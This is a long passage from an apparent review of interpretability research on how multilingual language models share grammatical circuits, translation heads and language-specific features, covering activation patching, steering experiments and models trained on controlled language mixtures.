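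### Categories that don't line up

The same grammatical label can refer to different things in two languages. Finnish has many more cases than German and uses endings for some meanings that German expresses with a preposition. "In the school" is "koulussa" in Finnish and "in der Schule" in German, where the noun is in the dative. Comparing only languages that have a dative misses such equivalences. It can also make two categories look more alike than they are, because languages use the same named case for different purposes. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that SAEs are best suited to properties that are either present or absent, and might break up a system with many values that the model represents in some other way.

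Grammatical gender can differ between languages for the same object. The sun is masculine in French ("le soleil") and feminine in German ("die Sonne"), so no feature for the sun itself could predict its gender in both. A feature could still track the grammatical category, but English shows gender mainly on pronouns such as "he" and "she", which usually refer to people. A gender feature that is influential in both English and French may therefore represent male and female people more than grammatical gender. The steering test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because its gender examples are all about people, such as Louis and Charlotte in French. Sentences about objects such as tables and spoons, in languages that give them a gender, would be a better test.

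Language models may mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer this from experiments on Pythia-70M, in which they could make the model produce singular verbs by removing plural features from the subject, and plural verbs by adding them. The corresponding singular features were less effective. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. These experiments used only English, but if Llama-3-8B handles other languages in the same way, steering towards the singular, as in the dinosaur example, is harder than steering towards the plural. A low success rate for a singular feature would then be weak evidence against sharing, and plural features would provide a fairer test.

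Some grammatical features also belong mainly to one language. Among the features that Andrylie and colleagues classed as language-specific in Llama 3.2 1B, one responds mostly to Bulgarian prefixes and endings, including those for tense, number, gender and case. The plural feature in Llama-3-8B, by contrast, covers a single category in many languages. A feature for Bulgarian endings might work together with a shared feature like this one, helping the model to recognise or produce the right word form while the shared feature represents that the noun is plural.

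## Agreement circuits compared by activation patching

Activation patching directly tests which parts of a model use information to predict the next word, whereas counting features or training probes can show only that the model has the same information in two languages. Subject-verb agreement suits patching because changing only the subject changes the correct verb form.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that handle the language. Patching a part that behaves the same way on both prompts has no effect, however much the model depends on it.

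The direction of copying also affects what the test shows. Copying a part's activations from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether that part is enough to restore the right answer. Copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one may do little harm because the other takes over. If both heads are required, restoring only one achieves nothing.

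### Two earlier comparisons

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compares subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B. In both languages, one attention head in layer 13 has the largest effect on whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb. The head's output varies mainly along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responds to this direction. The neuron's value is positive after a plural subject, making "are" and "were" more likely, and negative after a singular one, making "is" and "has" more likely.

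The researchers then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish prompts with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction on prompts with plural subjects switched the model to singular verbs. Its other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the edit was fairly specific to number. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects.

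English and Spanish both mark number on verbs, so this result doesn't show what happens when one language has a grammatical process that the other lacks. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with English and Chinese. The researchers began with a task that works the same way in both languages, completing "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". In BLOOM-560M, they recorded how often each head made a large contribution. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English. The important heads also had the same functions in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other one.

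An English-only model and a Chinese-only model had largely the same kinds of heads for this task. Two languages can therefore have similar circuits without sharing any components, so evidence of sharing has to come from a single model that uses the same components for both.

In their second task, the researchers tested the past tense, which English marks on the verb ("walked") and Chinese does not. In Qwen2-0.5B, the heads that copy the verb from earlier in the prompt were important in both languages, but two heads that promote past-tense forms were often active only in English. Removing the last few MLP blocks reduced English accuracy from 97% to 47%, about chance for a choice between two verb forms. In Chinese, the model ranked the right verb first about 25% of the time before the removal and 24% after it. The Chinese score was already low but had room to fall, so these blocks seem to perform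 a step needed only in English.

### Verb forms in 29 languages

Each study compared only two languages, so it was hard to tell whether sharing depends on how closely related the languages are or on whether they need the same grammatical process. Gidi and colleagues compared 29 languages in six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In 24 of the languages, the present-tense verb changes with the subject in the cases they tested, but in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it does not. English is in between, because it adds *-s* only after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun.

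The prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and the model supplies the verb form. Each language has its own translation of this template. The "clean" prompt contains the subject whose verb form the researchers want to restore, and the "corrupted" prompt contains a different subject. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run.

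For the conjugating languages, they kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Spanish "meto" and "metes" qualify because the tokenizer splits them into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", while "conozco" and "conoces" diverge before the last token and were excluded. For each comparison, they used 50 prompts that the model answered correctly.

They measured each head's effect in two ways. Both use the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, called logits. Target-logit recovery is the average change in the score of the right form:

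target-logit recovery = score of the clean form after patching − its score in the corrupted run

Minimal-pair recovery uses the gap between the two competing forms, which is the score of the clean form minus the score of the corrupted form. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

minimal-pair recovery = (gap after patching − gap in corrupted run) ÷ (gap in clean run − gap in corrupted run)

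Suppose the clean prompt ends in "tú" and should be followed by "comes" ("you eat"), while the corrupted one ends in "yo" and should be followed by "como" ("I eat"). In the clean run, "comes" scores 12 and "como" 9, a gap of 3. In the corrupted run, they score 8 and 13, a gap of −5. If patching one head changes the corrupted scores to 9.5 and 12.5, the gap becomes −3. Target-logit recovery is 9.5 − 8 = 1.5. Minimal-pair recovery is the change in the gap divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted gaps, or 2/8 = 0.25.

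Minimal-pair recovery isolates the choice between two verb forms, but it can't be calculated for a language like Swedish, where "talar" ("speak") is used with every subject, so there is no competing form. Target-logit recovery works for every language but is less specific, because a head can raise the score of "talar" for reasons unrelated to agreement.

Each language has a map with one number per head. The researchers correlated the maps of two languages within the same model, for the same pair of subjects and direction of patching. With minimal-pair recovery, the mean correlation between conjugating languages was 0.59. It was positive for every pair of subjects, and high values were not confined to a few closely related languages. With target-logit recovery, the correlations were lower and more variable.

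A correlation of 0.59 means that one language's map accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's (0.59² = 0.35). The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had nearly the same important heads and others had little in common. The comparison also used the size of each effect without its sign, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another would count as a match.

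Zero is probably too low a baseline for these correlations. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between unrelated tasks, which suggests that some heads are important for almost any task, although they used a different model and method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, though only three were attention heads. The non-conjugating languages provide a better baseline because their prompts have the same form. Under target-logit recovery, two conjugating languages were much more similar to each other than a conjugating language was to a non-conjugating one, in every model family. Heads that are important for any prompt of this form can't explain that difference.

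### Why English is informative

Languages that conjugate verbs may differ in many other ways from languages that don't, which makes comparisons between the two groups less reliable. English allows the comparison within a single language because its verbs change form for some subjects and not others. The verb is the same in "I speak" and "you speak" but gains an *-s* in "he speaks". The vocabulary, the alphabet and the amount of English training text are the same in both cases.

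In all six models, the important heads for English were more like those for conjugating languages when the comparison involved a third-person singular subject. The shift was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. If the language alone decided which heads the model used, changing the subject from "you" to "he" should have made no difference.

The correlations between conjugating languages are evidence against another possible explanation, that languages in general resemble one another more for the subjects that happen to require *-s* in English.

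| Subjects compared | Spanish forms | Does the English verb change? | Mean correlation between conjugating languages, by patching direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, you | hablo, hablas | No | 0.69, 0.63 |
| we, they | hablamos, hablan | No | 0.52, 0.50 |
| I, he | hablo, habla | Yes | 0.60, 0.64 |
| he, they | habla, hablan | Yes | 0.56, 0.54 |

The average is 0.59 both for the subjects where English changes the verb and for those where it doesn't. These figures use minimal-pair recovery, but the English result has to use target-logit recovery, so the check is indirect. Also, when the right answer is "speak" in both runs, patching may have only a small effect on its score, and a map of small effects would be noisy and correlate weakly with any other map. Some of the rise for *-s* could therefore come from a clearer signal. Repeating the measurement on separate sets of English prompts would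 show how reliable each map is.

### What the shared heads attend to

Gidi and colleagues compared the 20 most important attention heads for each language by measuring how much of each head's attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. About 29% went to the pronoun in conjugating languages, where it determines the verb form, compared with 18% in non-conjugating languages.

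When a head was in the top 20 for two conjugating languages, it divided its attention very similarly in both, with a mean similarity of about 0.93. This fits the idea that the head has the same function in each language, but a high score is easy to reach with only three categories, one of which takes up about 70% of the attention. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a cosine similarity of 0.98. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.93, because averages hide differences between individual heads. A fairer test would compare the 0.93 with the similarity between different heads. The difference in attention to the pronoun is more informative than these similarity scores.

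The similarity between languages also increased during training. Both measures trended upward across checkpoints of BLOOM-1b7 from step 1,000 to step 300,000, though minimal-pair recovery was noisier. Some pairs of languages became similar early and then levelled off, while others converged more gradually. The shared heads in this model therefore seem to result from training, not from the architecture alone.

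Patching whole attention heads leaves out the MLP blocks, which contained the number neuron in Gemma 2B and the English-only part of the past-tense circuit in Qwen2. Sharing may be lower at the level of neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* concludes that most agreement neurons in XGLM are specific to one language, even though most of the languages studied are closely related.

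### Moving a grammatical direction between languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, also from August 2026, tests a finer unit than a head. Its researchers look for a single direction in the residual stream that controls a grammatical choice in one language, then use that direction to change the same choice in another. They tested 15 languages in four models, with up to 13 languages for each of three constructions:

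- number agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are"
- the gender of a pronoun, as in "Mary lied because she"
- sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" stands for the object and nothing has to follow the verb

To find the direction, they use distributed alignment search. It starts with two activations from the same place in the model, b from the sentence about one man and s from the sentence about several. It then replaces b with:

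new activation = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here a is the direction, b·a is the strength of b along it, and s·a is the strength of s along it. If these strengths are −2 and 3, the formula adds five times the direction to b and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Training adjusts a until this swap makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". The researchers learn a separate direction for each layer and position in the sentence.

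They then apply the English direction to Italian sentences, for example. The transfer score measures how much this raises the probability of the other verb form relative to the original one. The main comparisons use the best layer at each position.

Because the direction is learned, it might exploit something peculiar to the training examples. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, warn that earlier studies with learned interventions did not check this sufficiently, so they also tested directions trained on "is" and "are" with "has" and "have". For number agreement, transfer between languages still clearly exceeded transfer to arbitrary words or to a different construction, so the direction does not depend on one pair of words. For the "what" sentences, the advantage over arbitrary words was mostly not statistically significant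 when the words changed. With the original words, transfer between languages exceeded both controls for all three constructions in all four models.

### Typological distance, tokens and scripts

Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar structures. The researchers measured typological distance with lang2vec, which describes each language's syntax as a list of features. In a regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance lowered the transfer score for number agreement by 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the position in the sentence. The relationship was also negative and significant for the other two constructions. Model size had no significant effect of its own.

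Similar languages also tend to share related words and tokens. Tokenizer overlap, measured by how similar two languages' token frequencies are, correlated with typological distance, the proportion of related words and a measure from a second database of grammatical features. The study included too few languages to separate these influences, so shared tokens may contribute to the transfer. Shared tokens can't account for all of the transfer, because it also exceeded the controls between languages written in different scripts. The languages tested include Russian in Cyrillic, Farsi in Arabic script, and Japanese and Korean.

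Models that share no parameters provide further evidence that tokens are not the whole explanation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared 36 pairs of monolingual models and found that syntactic distance was the best single predictor of how similarly two models arranged their representations of matching sentences (r = −0.60), ahead of distance on the language family tree. Two separate models cannot become similar by reusing the same internal representation of a token, though this result concerns whole sentences rather than agreement.

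Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found a similar relationship across 57 languages in Gemma 3 4B. For each language, they picked the 1% of units in the residual stream that best distinguished correct from incorrect agreement. Languages with more similar syntax shared more of these units. For agreement in general, English shared 10% of its units with Russian but only 2.2% with Chinese, against 1% expected by chance. Much of Chinese agreement involves choosing the right classifier for a noun, so the low figure may reflect a different operation as well as greater syntactic distance from English. The comparison between languages is a correlation and does not show that the shared units affect the model's answers in both.

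*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) gives reason for caution about attributing poor transfer to the distance between languages. Rahbar trained probes on XGLM-1.7B to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement in 17 languages. The probes transferred less well between distant languages (r = −0.66), but they also worked less well within the more unusual languages. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic they did no better than chance, so probes trained on those languages can't show whether agreement information transfers. Without those four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47, although removing them also narrowed the range of distances.

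Rahbar then steered the model in one language with a direction from another. For every source language, this strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences more, on average, than a random direction did. The benefit showed no significant trend with distance between the languages (p = 0.155) in a test that accounted for each language appearing in 32 of the 272 ordered pairs. The benefit fell significantly with distance when Rahbar treated the pairs as independent (p = 0.0006).

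The regression in the August 2026 study partly accounts for this problem by giving each language its own general level of transfer. But it uses at most 13 languages per construction, and it doesn't model the possibility that some languages are more sensitive to distance than others. So the evidence that grammatical directions work across languages is stronger than the evidence that their effect declines steadily with distance.

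### Language family or the same operation

Languages grouped only loosely by family in the August 2026 transfer study, which is evidence against family relationships determining sharing. The study scored how cleanly the families separated, on a scale where 1 means tight groups and 0 means no separation. For number agreement, the scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.24. Transfer within families was significantly better than transfer in general for some positions and models, but not for most.

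The results from Gidi and colleagues are more direct evidence for the role of the operation. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are Germanic languages, like German and Icelandic, yet as a group the non-conjugating languages had different important heads from the conjugating ones. When English needed *-s*, its important heads became more like those of the conjugating languages. No fixed property of English, including its family, can explain that change. I think the need for the same operation therefore better explains when models reuse agreement heads. Structural similarity may affect how well the details carry over, such as the exact direction that represents number.

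Language family could still matter more than these studies suggest, because 20 of the 24 conjugating languages are Indo-European. The other four are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish. A sharper test would be whether German's map of important heads is closer to that of Turkish, which is unrelated but conjugates its verbs, or to that of Swedish, a close relative that doesn't.

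## Changing the meaning or the language of a translation by intervention

In the agreement experiments, the model only had to choose a verb form within one language. Translation requires it to carry a meaning from one language into another, so researchers can change either the meaning or the output language and check whether the other stays the same.

### Swapping "book" and "lemon"

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tried to change the meaning or the language of a translation by activation patching in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Each prompt contained five example word translations followed by a sixth word to translate. In their illustration, the word to translate is "book" in one prompt, from German to Italian, and "lemon" in the other, from French to Chinese.

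The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon". From layer 17 it answered "libro", the Italian for "book".

The result in the late layers is unsurprising, because the copied activation already contains most of the answer. The middle layers are more informative. There, the last token's activation contains the output language but not yet the concept, so copying it switches the model to Italian, while later layers still retrieve "lemon" from earlier in the prompt. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

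To change only the concept, the researchers moved the edit to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced its activations, from a chosen layer to the end of the model, with those of the German word for "book". The model then output the Chinese word for "book", as long as the replacement started no later than layer 15.

This still doesn't show that German and Chinese share a concept of "book", because the model could have separate machinery for turning German words into Chinese ones. Eight languages would need 56 such mechanisms, one for each ordered pair. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept over five prompts with different input languages. If concept and language are separate parts of the activation, then:

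activation for a word = concept part + language part

average over five languages = concept part + average of the five language parts

Averaging activations across languages preserved the concept and made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single language's activation did. If concept and language were entangled, a mechanism specific to one language pair should not have been able to use the average. Averaging over different example words within one language pair did not help, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement.

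The five input languages included Chinese, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained the answer, which weakens the main result. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers inserted averaged activations into prompts that ask for a dictionary definition, and for English definitions, none of the averaged words was English. Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as good as those it wrote when given the word normally.

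These results cover only simple, picturable nouns. Dumas and colleagues did not test words without close equivalents in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also copied whole activations, so the results support a shared concept but don't identify which features represent it.

### Heads that many language pairs use

Brinton and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that do the translating, using whole sentences. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, with all 56 ordered pairs of English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. For each pair they took 100 correct translations and measured how much the model's preference for each one depends on having read the right source sentence:

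preference = log-probability of the translation after its own source sentence − its log-probability after a different source sentence

They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head contributes to this preference at the last token before the translation begins.

A head might score highly just because it reacts to any change in the source sentence. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with target sentences that translated neither source. The ten strongest heads had more effect on real translations than on these mismatched ones, 5.2 times as much in Llama and 4.3 times as much in Aya. In another control, the model had to repeat a sentence in the same language, and the heads had much less effect there too. The strongest head in Llama had an average score of 1.08 on translation, 0.20 on mismatched sentences and 0.14 on copying.

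The translation heads are in layers 13–14 of Llama and 15–20 of Aya, around the middle of each model. They are largely the same for every language pair. Of the ten heads with the strongest translation-specific effect in Llama, nine ranked in the top 30 for all 56 directions, and the tenth did so for 55. Each of the most widely used heads either helped the right translation for almost all language pairs or hindered it for almost all of them, though Hindi and Hebrew differed somewhat from the other languages.

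A shared head can carry different features in different languages, as with agreement, so Brinton and colleagues repeated the analysis with SAE features. The pattern was similar, but the features separated translation from the controls less clearly than the heads did, and a few of the top features were associated with the same-language condition. The evidence for a shared set of translation heads is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared set of features.

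### What "task-agnostic" means here

The paper's subtitle calls the shared space task-agnostic, meaning the model also uses it for tasks in a single language. To test this, the researchers took the ten most helpful heads for each target language and replaced their outputs with their averages. BLEU translation scores, which are based on word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell about twice as much as when they did this to random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, again more than with random heads.

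The result for grammar is weaker. Removing the heads reduced Llama's preference for grammatical sentences by 0.092, from a baseline of 8.64, while removing random heads reduced it by 0.069. In Aya, removing random heads had a larger effect (0.045 against 0.026). The result was clearer for heads that work against correct translations. Removing them raised the preference by 0.179 in Llama and 0.072 in Aya, whereas removing random heads slightly lowered it. Some heads therefore matter for more than translation, but "task-agnostic" is too strong a term for the group, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the heads are not completely task-agnostic.

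The hypothesis also predicts that training a model on text in a language, without translations, can improve its translation from that language. The researchers trained Llama further on text that was 80% Xhosa, with no translations, and compared it with a version trained on paired Xhosa and English sentences. For Xhosa to English, BLEU rose from 16.8 to 24.8 without translations and 24.9 with them. For English to Xhosa, it rose from 1.4 to 2.5 without translations and 4.3 with them. In a smaller Aya model, the unpaired text recovered 73% of the gain into English and did slightly better than paired text into Xhosa. Both models were presumably trained on some translations originally, so the experiment shows how they can extend a shared space but not how they first acquire one.

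### The features that recur but do little

These results seem to conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that only one of 22 recurring features in each model reliably controlled translation. They were repeating and extending an experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026). *Finding the Translation Switch* describes the original search of Gemma 2 2B for features that start the model translating. Wu and colleagues began with features active on at least 60% of English–Chinese prompts and narrowed 1,004 candidates to 45. Strengthening one of these reduced unfaithful outputs, such as untranslated or empty ones, from 19% to 10% for Chinese and from 42% to 29% for Arabic. They called this feature's function language-agnostic, but every source sentence in the test was in English.

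Nguyen and colleagues ran the search separately in each of their four settings. They kept features that were frequently and strongly active at key points in the prompt, then applied a consistency filter, which keeps a feature if removing it always changes the activation in nearly the same direction. Between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting for Gemma 2, and between 45 and 206 for Gemma 3.

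The consistency filter may be less strict than it sounds. In Wu and colleagues' equations, editing one feature changes the reconstructed activation by a multiple of that feature's direction. If the change is measured at the layer where the edit is made, almost any single feature would look consistent, whether or not later layers use it.

The 42 features that failed the final test failed in different ways. The table shows some of them beside the two that passed. The figures are changes in COMET, an automatic score for translation quality that correlates well with human ratings. Each range covers the four settings.

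| Model | Feature | Strength doubled | Feature removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Layer 10, 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −5.9 to −0.5 | Passes |
| Gemma 2 | Layer 11, 3151 | −2.0 to −0.1 | +0.2 to +1.0 | Opposite of expected |
| Gemma 2 | Layer 25, 348 | −19.7 to −2.0 | −12.1 to +3.0 | Mostly harmful either way |
| Gemma 3 | Layer 20, 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −4.2 to −3.3 | Passes |
| Gemma 3 | Layer 6, 40 | 0.0 to +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.1 | Almost no effect |
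| Gemma 3 | Layer 12, 273 | −6.4 to −1.4 | −19.7 to −10.5 | Harmful either way |

The conclusion depends heavily on the test, as the last row shows. Removing feature 273 damaged translation in all four settings, far more than removing the feature that passed did. Feature 273 failed because doubling it also did harm, which rules it out as a simple translation switch. But a feature whose normal strength is already right could do harm when either removed or doubled, and it would still be a shared feature in the causal sense.

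The two successful features were also effective in a wider test with 23 combinations of instruction, source and target language. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature improved every combination and removing it made every one worse. In Gemma 3, doubling it significantly improved 19 of the 23, and removing it made 22 worse. Only Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction neither improved significantly when the feature was doubled nor got worse when it was removed.

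These features seem to represent the task of translating and to contain little information about what to translate or into which language. On English-to-Chinese prompts, Gemma 2 failed to produce Chinese 36% of the time. Doubling the feature cut this to 22%, and removing it raised it to 53%. Given a news report about strikes in Germany, the unedited model described the report in English and then translated it, but without the feature it gave only an English summary. Doubling the feature did not consistently help the model summarise texts or find names in them.

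That explains much of the apparent conflict with Brinton and colleagues. The search required features to be active on most translation prompts, whatever the sentences were about, so it excluded features for particular meanings such as "book". The one success in 22 is therefore not an estimate of how many shared concept features affect translation. Nguyen and colleagues also edited one feature at a time, whereas Brinton and colleagues disabled ten heads together. If several features can have the same effect, removing any one may change little.

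### Features that set the output language

If the meaning is shared, something else has to determine the language of the output. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models parallel sentences in ten languages and scored every feature for each language:

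score = average strength in that language − average strength in the other nine

For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. Removing the directions of a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and barely affected the others. The separation isn't perfect, because in six layers of Gemma 2 2B the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. The features also respond to context as well as spelling, since a Spanish feature became more active on a French or Korean noun when the noun followed a Spanish sentence.

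Deng and colleagues then tried to make models continue a text in a different language. They calculated a steering vector, the difference between a model's average activations in the two languages, and added it only at tokens where the original language's SAE features were active. Success rates ranged from 72% to 97% across nine languages and three models. This method beat adding the vector at every token in 21 of 27 cases, though the number of layers also rose from one to three. The SAE features were used only to select the tokens, and the change of language came from the ordinary steering vector.

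Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed a single feature in Gemma 2 9B while the model continued English prompts such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". The output was in the intended language 98% of the time for Chinese, 94% for Japanese, 89% for Spanish and 85% for French. These are the best results from three candidate features per layer, and the edit worked best in the middle-to-late layers.

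It is harder to tell whether steering preserved the meaning. Chou and colleagues compared each continuation with its English prompt using an automatic similarity score, and the averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.51. Two unsteered English outputs for the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.46. The steered model therefore seems to have stayed roughly on topic, but the two comparisons are not equivalent, and an open-ended prompt has no correct translation to check against.

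### Finding language features with random tokens

Many features that are active on every French sentence respond to things like spaces and punctuation. To filter these out, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, collect the features active on every one of about 100 sentences in the target language and discard any that are also active on every one of a set of random token sequences. Usually fewer than five remain. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top two increased prediction error almost only in the target language.

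English was an exception. Few English features were left after filtering, and removing them had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is mixed with general concepts. The filter may also contribute, because a vocabulary with many English word fragments could make English features active on the random sequences too.

The researchers then tested steering on a task with a correct answer. They asked models to translate an English sentence but did not name the target language, and they added a vector built from the language features. The score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs, averaged over twelve languages.

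| Model | LangFIR features | Difference between average activations | Language named in the prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5 | 15.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6 | 23.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 22.2 | 34.7 |

A handful of features can therefore set the language while preserving much of the meaning, but naming the language in the prompt works better. Steering did better on a second task, in which models read an English passage and answered a question about it in another language. LangFIR averaged 19.4 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 10.8 for naming the language, because models given the instruction usually answered in English anyway. Models with neither steering nor an instruction scored 13.2, probably because names and numbers are often the same in both languages. The benefit of steering is therefore smaller than the comparison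 with prompting suggests.

### What steering can and cannot prove

A successful language edit shows that shifting a model's activations along one direction is enough to change the output language, but not that the model itself uses SAE features as units, since a plain difference between average activations worked nearly as well as LangFIR. The researchers also tuned the layer and strength of their edits, so, as with grammatical steering, the success rates don't measure how much a feature contributes in normal use.

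Changing the language is weak evidence that the meaning is shared, as with the language swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The concept swap is stronger evidence because the model has to express a meaning taken from another language.

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the feature may already be strong enough or another feature may do the same job. Testing groups of features together would help, with random groups of equal strength as a control. To test concepts, researchers could repeat the "book" and "lemon" experiment but copy only the features active for "book" in several languages. If copying those features alone changed the answer to "book" in the target language, they would account for the effect that Dumas and colleagues found with whole activations.

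## Models trained on controlled mixtures of languages

The experiments so far show that released models reuse heads and features across languages, but not why. Comparing released models, such as Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, can't identify the cause, because they differ in too many ways. Researchers can instead train their own small models, changing one factor and keeping the rest the same, so that they can attribute any difference in sharing to that factor.

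Translated text in the training data might increase sharing between languages, because often placing an English sentence next to its Finnish translation could lead a model to represent the two alike. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) tested this with four models of 1.4 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text.

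All four models developed shared representations in the middle layers, to about the same degree. A measure of the correlation between the two languages' activations peaked at about 0.7 in each model, where 1 is a perfect match. In the model trained without sentence pairs, 50,716 of roughly 132,000 neurons carried almost no information about which language the text was in, compared with 50,696 in the model trained with the most pairs. The pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons. The ordinary web text may still have contained some translations, but a model evidently doesn't need a steady supply of them to form shared representations.

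If the total amount of training text is fixed, adding English leaves less text in other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates the effect of more English from the effect of less multilingual text by also adding English to a constant amount of multilingual text. Performance in the other languages then stayed about the same, even when English made up 60% of the total.

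Comparing bilingual and monolingual models is difficult because a bilingual model that has seen as much English as an English-only model has also had more training overall. *Double Trouble* (2026) therefore makes two comparisons. In one, both models get 1,500 steps of English and the bilingual model gets another 1,500 in a second language. In the other, both get 3,000 steps in total.

### Nine models in five languages

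Harrasse and colleagues trained nine models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese to study their features. They varied the share of English and divided the rest equally among the other languages.

| | 12-layer models | 4-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 178 million | 69 million |
| Training text | Web pages | Simple stories, translated into all five languages |
| Amount of text | 3.55 billion tokens | 1.37 billion tokens |
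| Share of English | 0%, 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% |

The total amount of text was fixed, so adding English meant using less text in the other languages. For the 12-layer models, Arabic fell from about 710 million tokens in the balanced mixture to 89 million in the mixture that was 90% English. A difference between the models trained on these two mixtures could come from having more English or less Arabic.

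The tokenizer, like the CLTs, was trained on equal amounts of text in each language. Harrasse and colleagues calculated the entropy score described earlier, which runs from 0 for a feature active in one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five. When averaging over a layer, they gave more weight to features that are active more often. This describes the layer's typical activity better than a simple average, but it also gives very common features a lot of influence, including any that respond to punctuation.

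### A shared middle, with or without English

In every 12-layer model, from the one trained on a balanced mixture to the one trained on 90% English, the score followed the pattern described earlier, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese showed the same pattern, with the score peaking in layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop multilingual middle layers without English and without a dominant language.

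Attribution graphs give some evidence that the middle layers represent meaning, which a high score alone doesn't show. Harrasse and colleagues traced prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" and found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. For prompts where the next word was a preposition, such as "It was a piece", the groups mostly belonged to one language. This difference is plausible because "seasons" has close equivalents in the other languages, while the choice of "of" depends on English grammar.

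The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, possibly because four layers leave little room for three separate stages. They were also trained on different text, on less of it, and on the same stories in every language, and any of these could also have contributed.

### Is sharing an "architectural property"?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude from the model without English that the shared space is a "fundamental architectural property", but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. They varied the training data and found the same pattern each time, which shows that the pattern doesn't depend on English. To show that the architecture produces it, they would have had to vary the architecture while keeping the data the same. All nine models are transformers of a similar design, and the one large change in design, from 12 layers to 4, removed the pattern.

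Architecture also can't be sufficient for sharing, because sharing changes during training while the architecture stays fixed. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* reports that in BLOOM-560M, the neurons for a given concept matched only weakly across languages after 1,000 training steps, but much better after 400,000.

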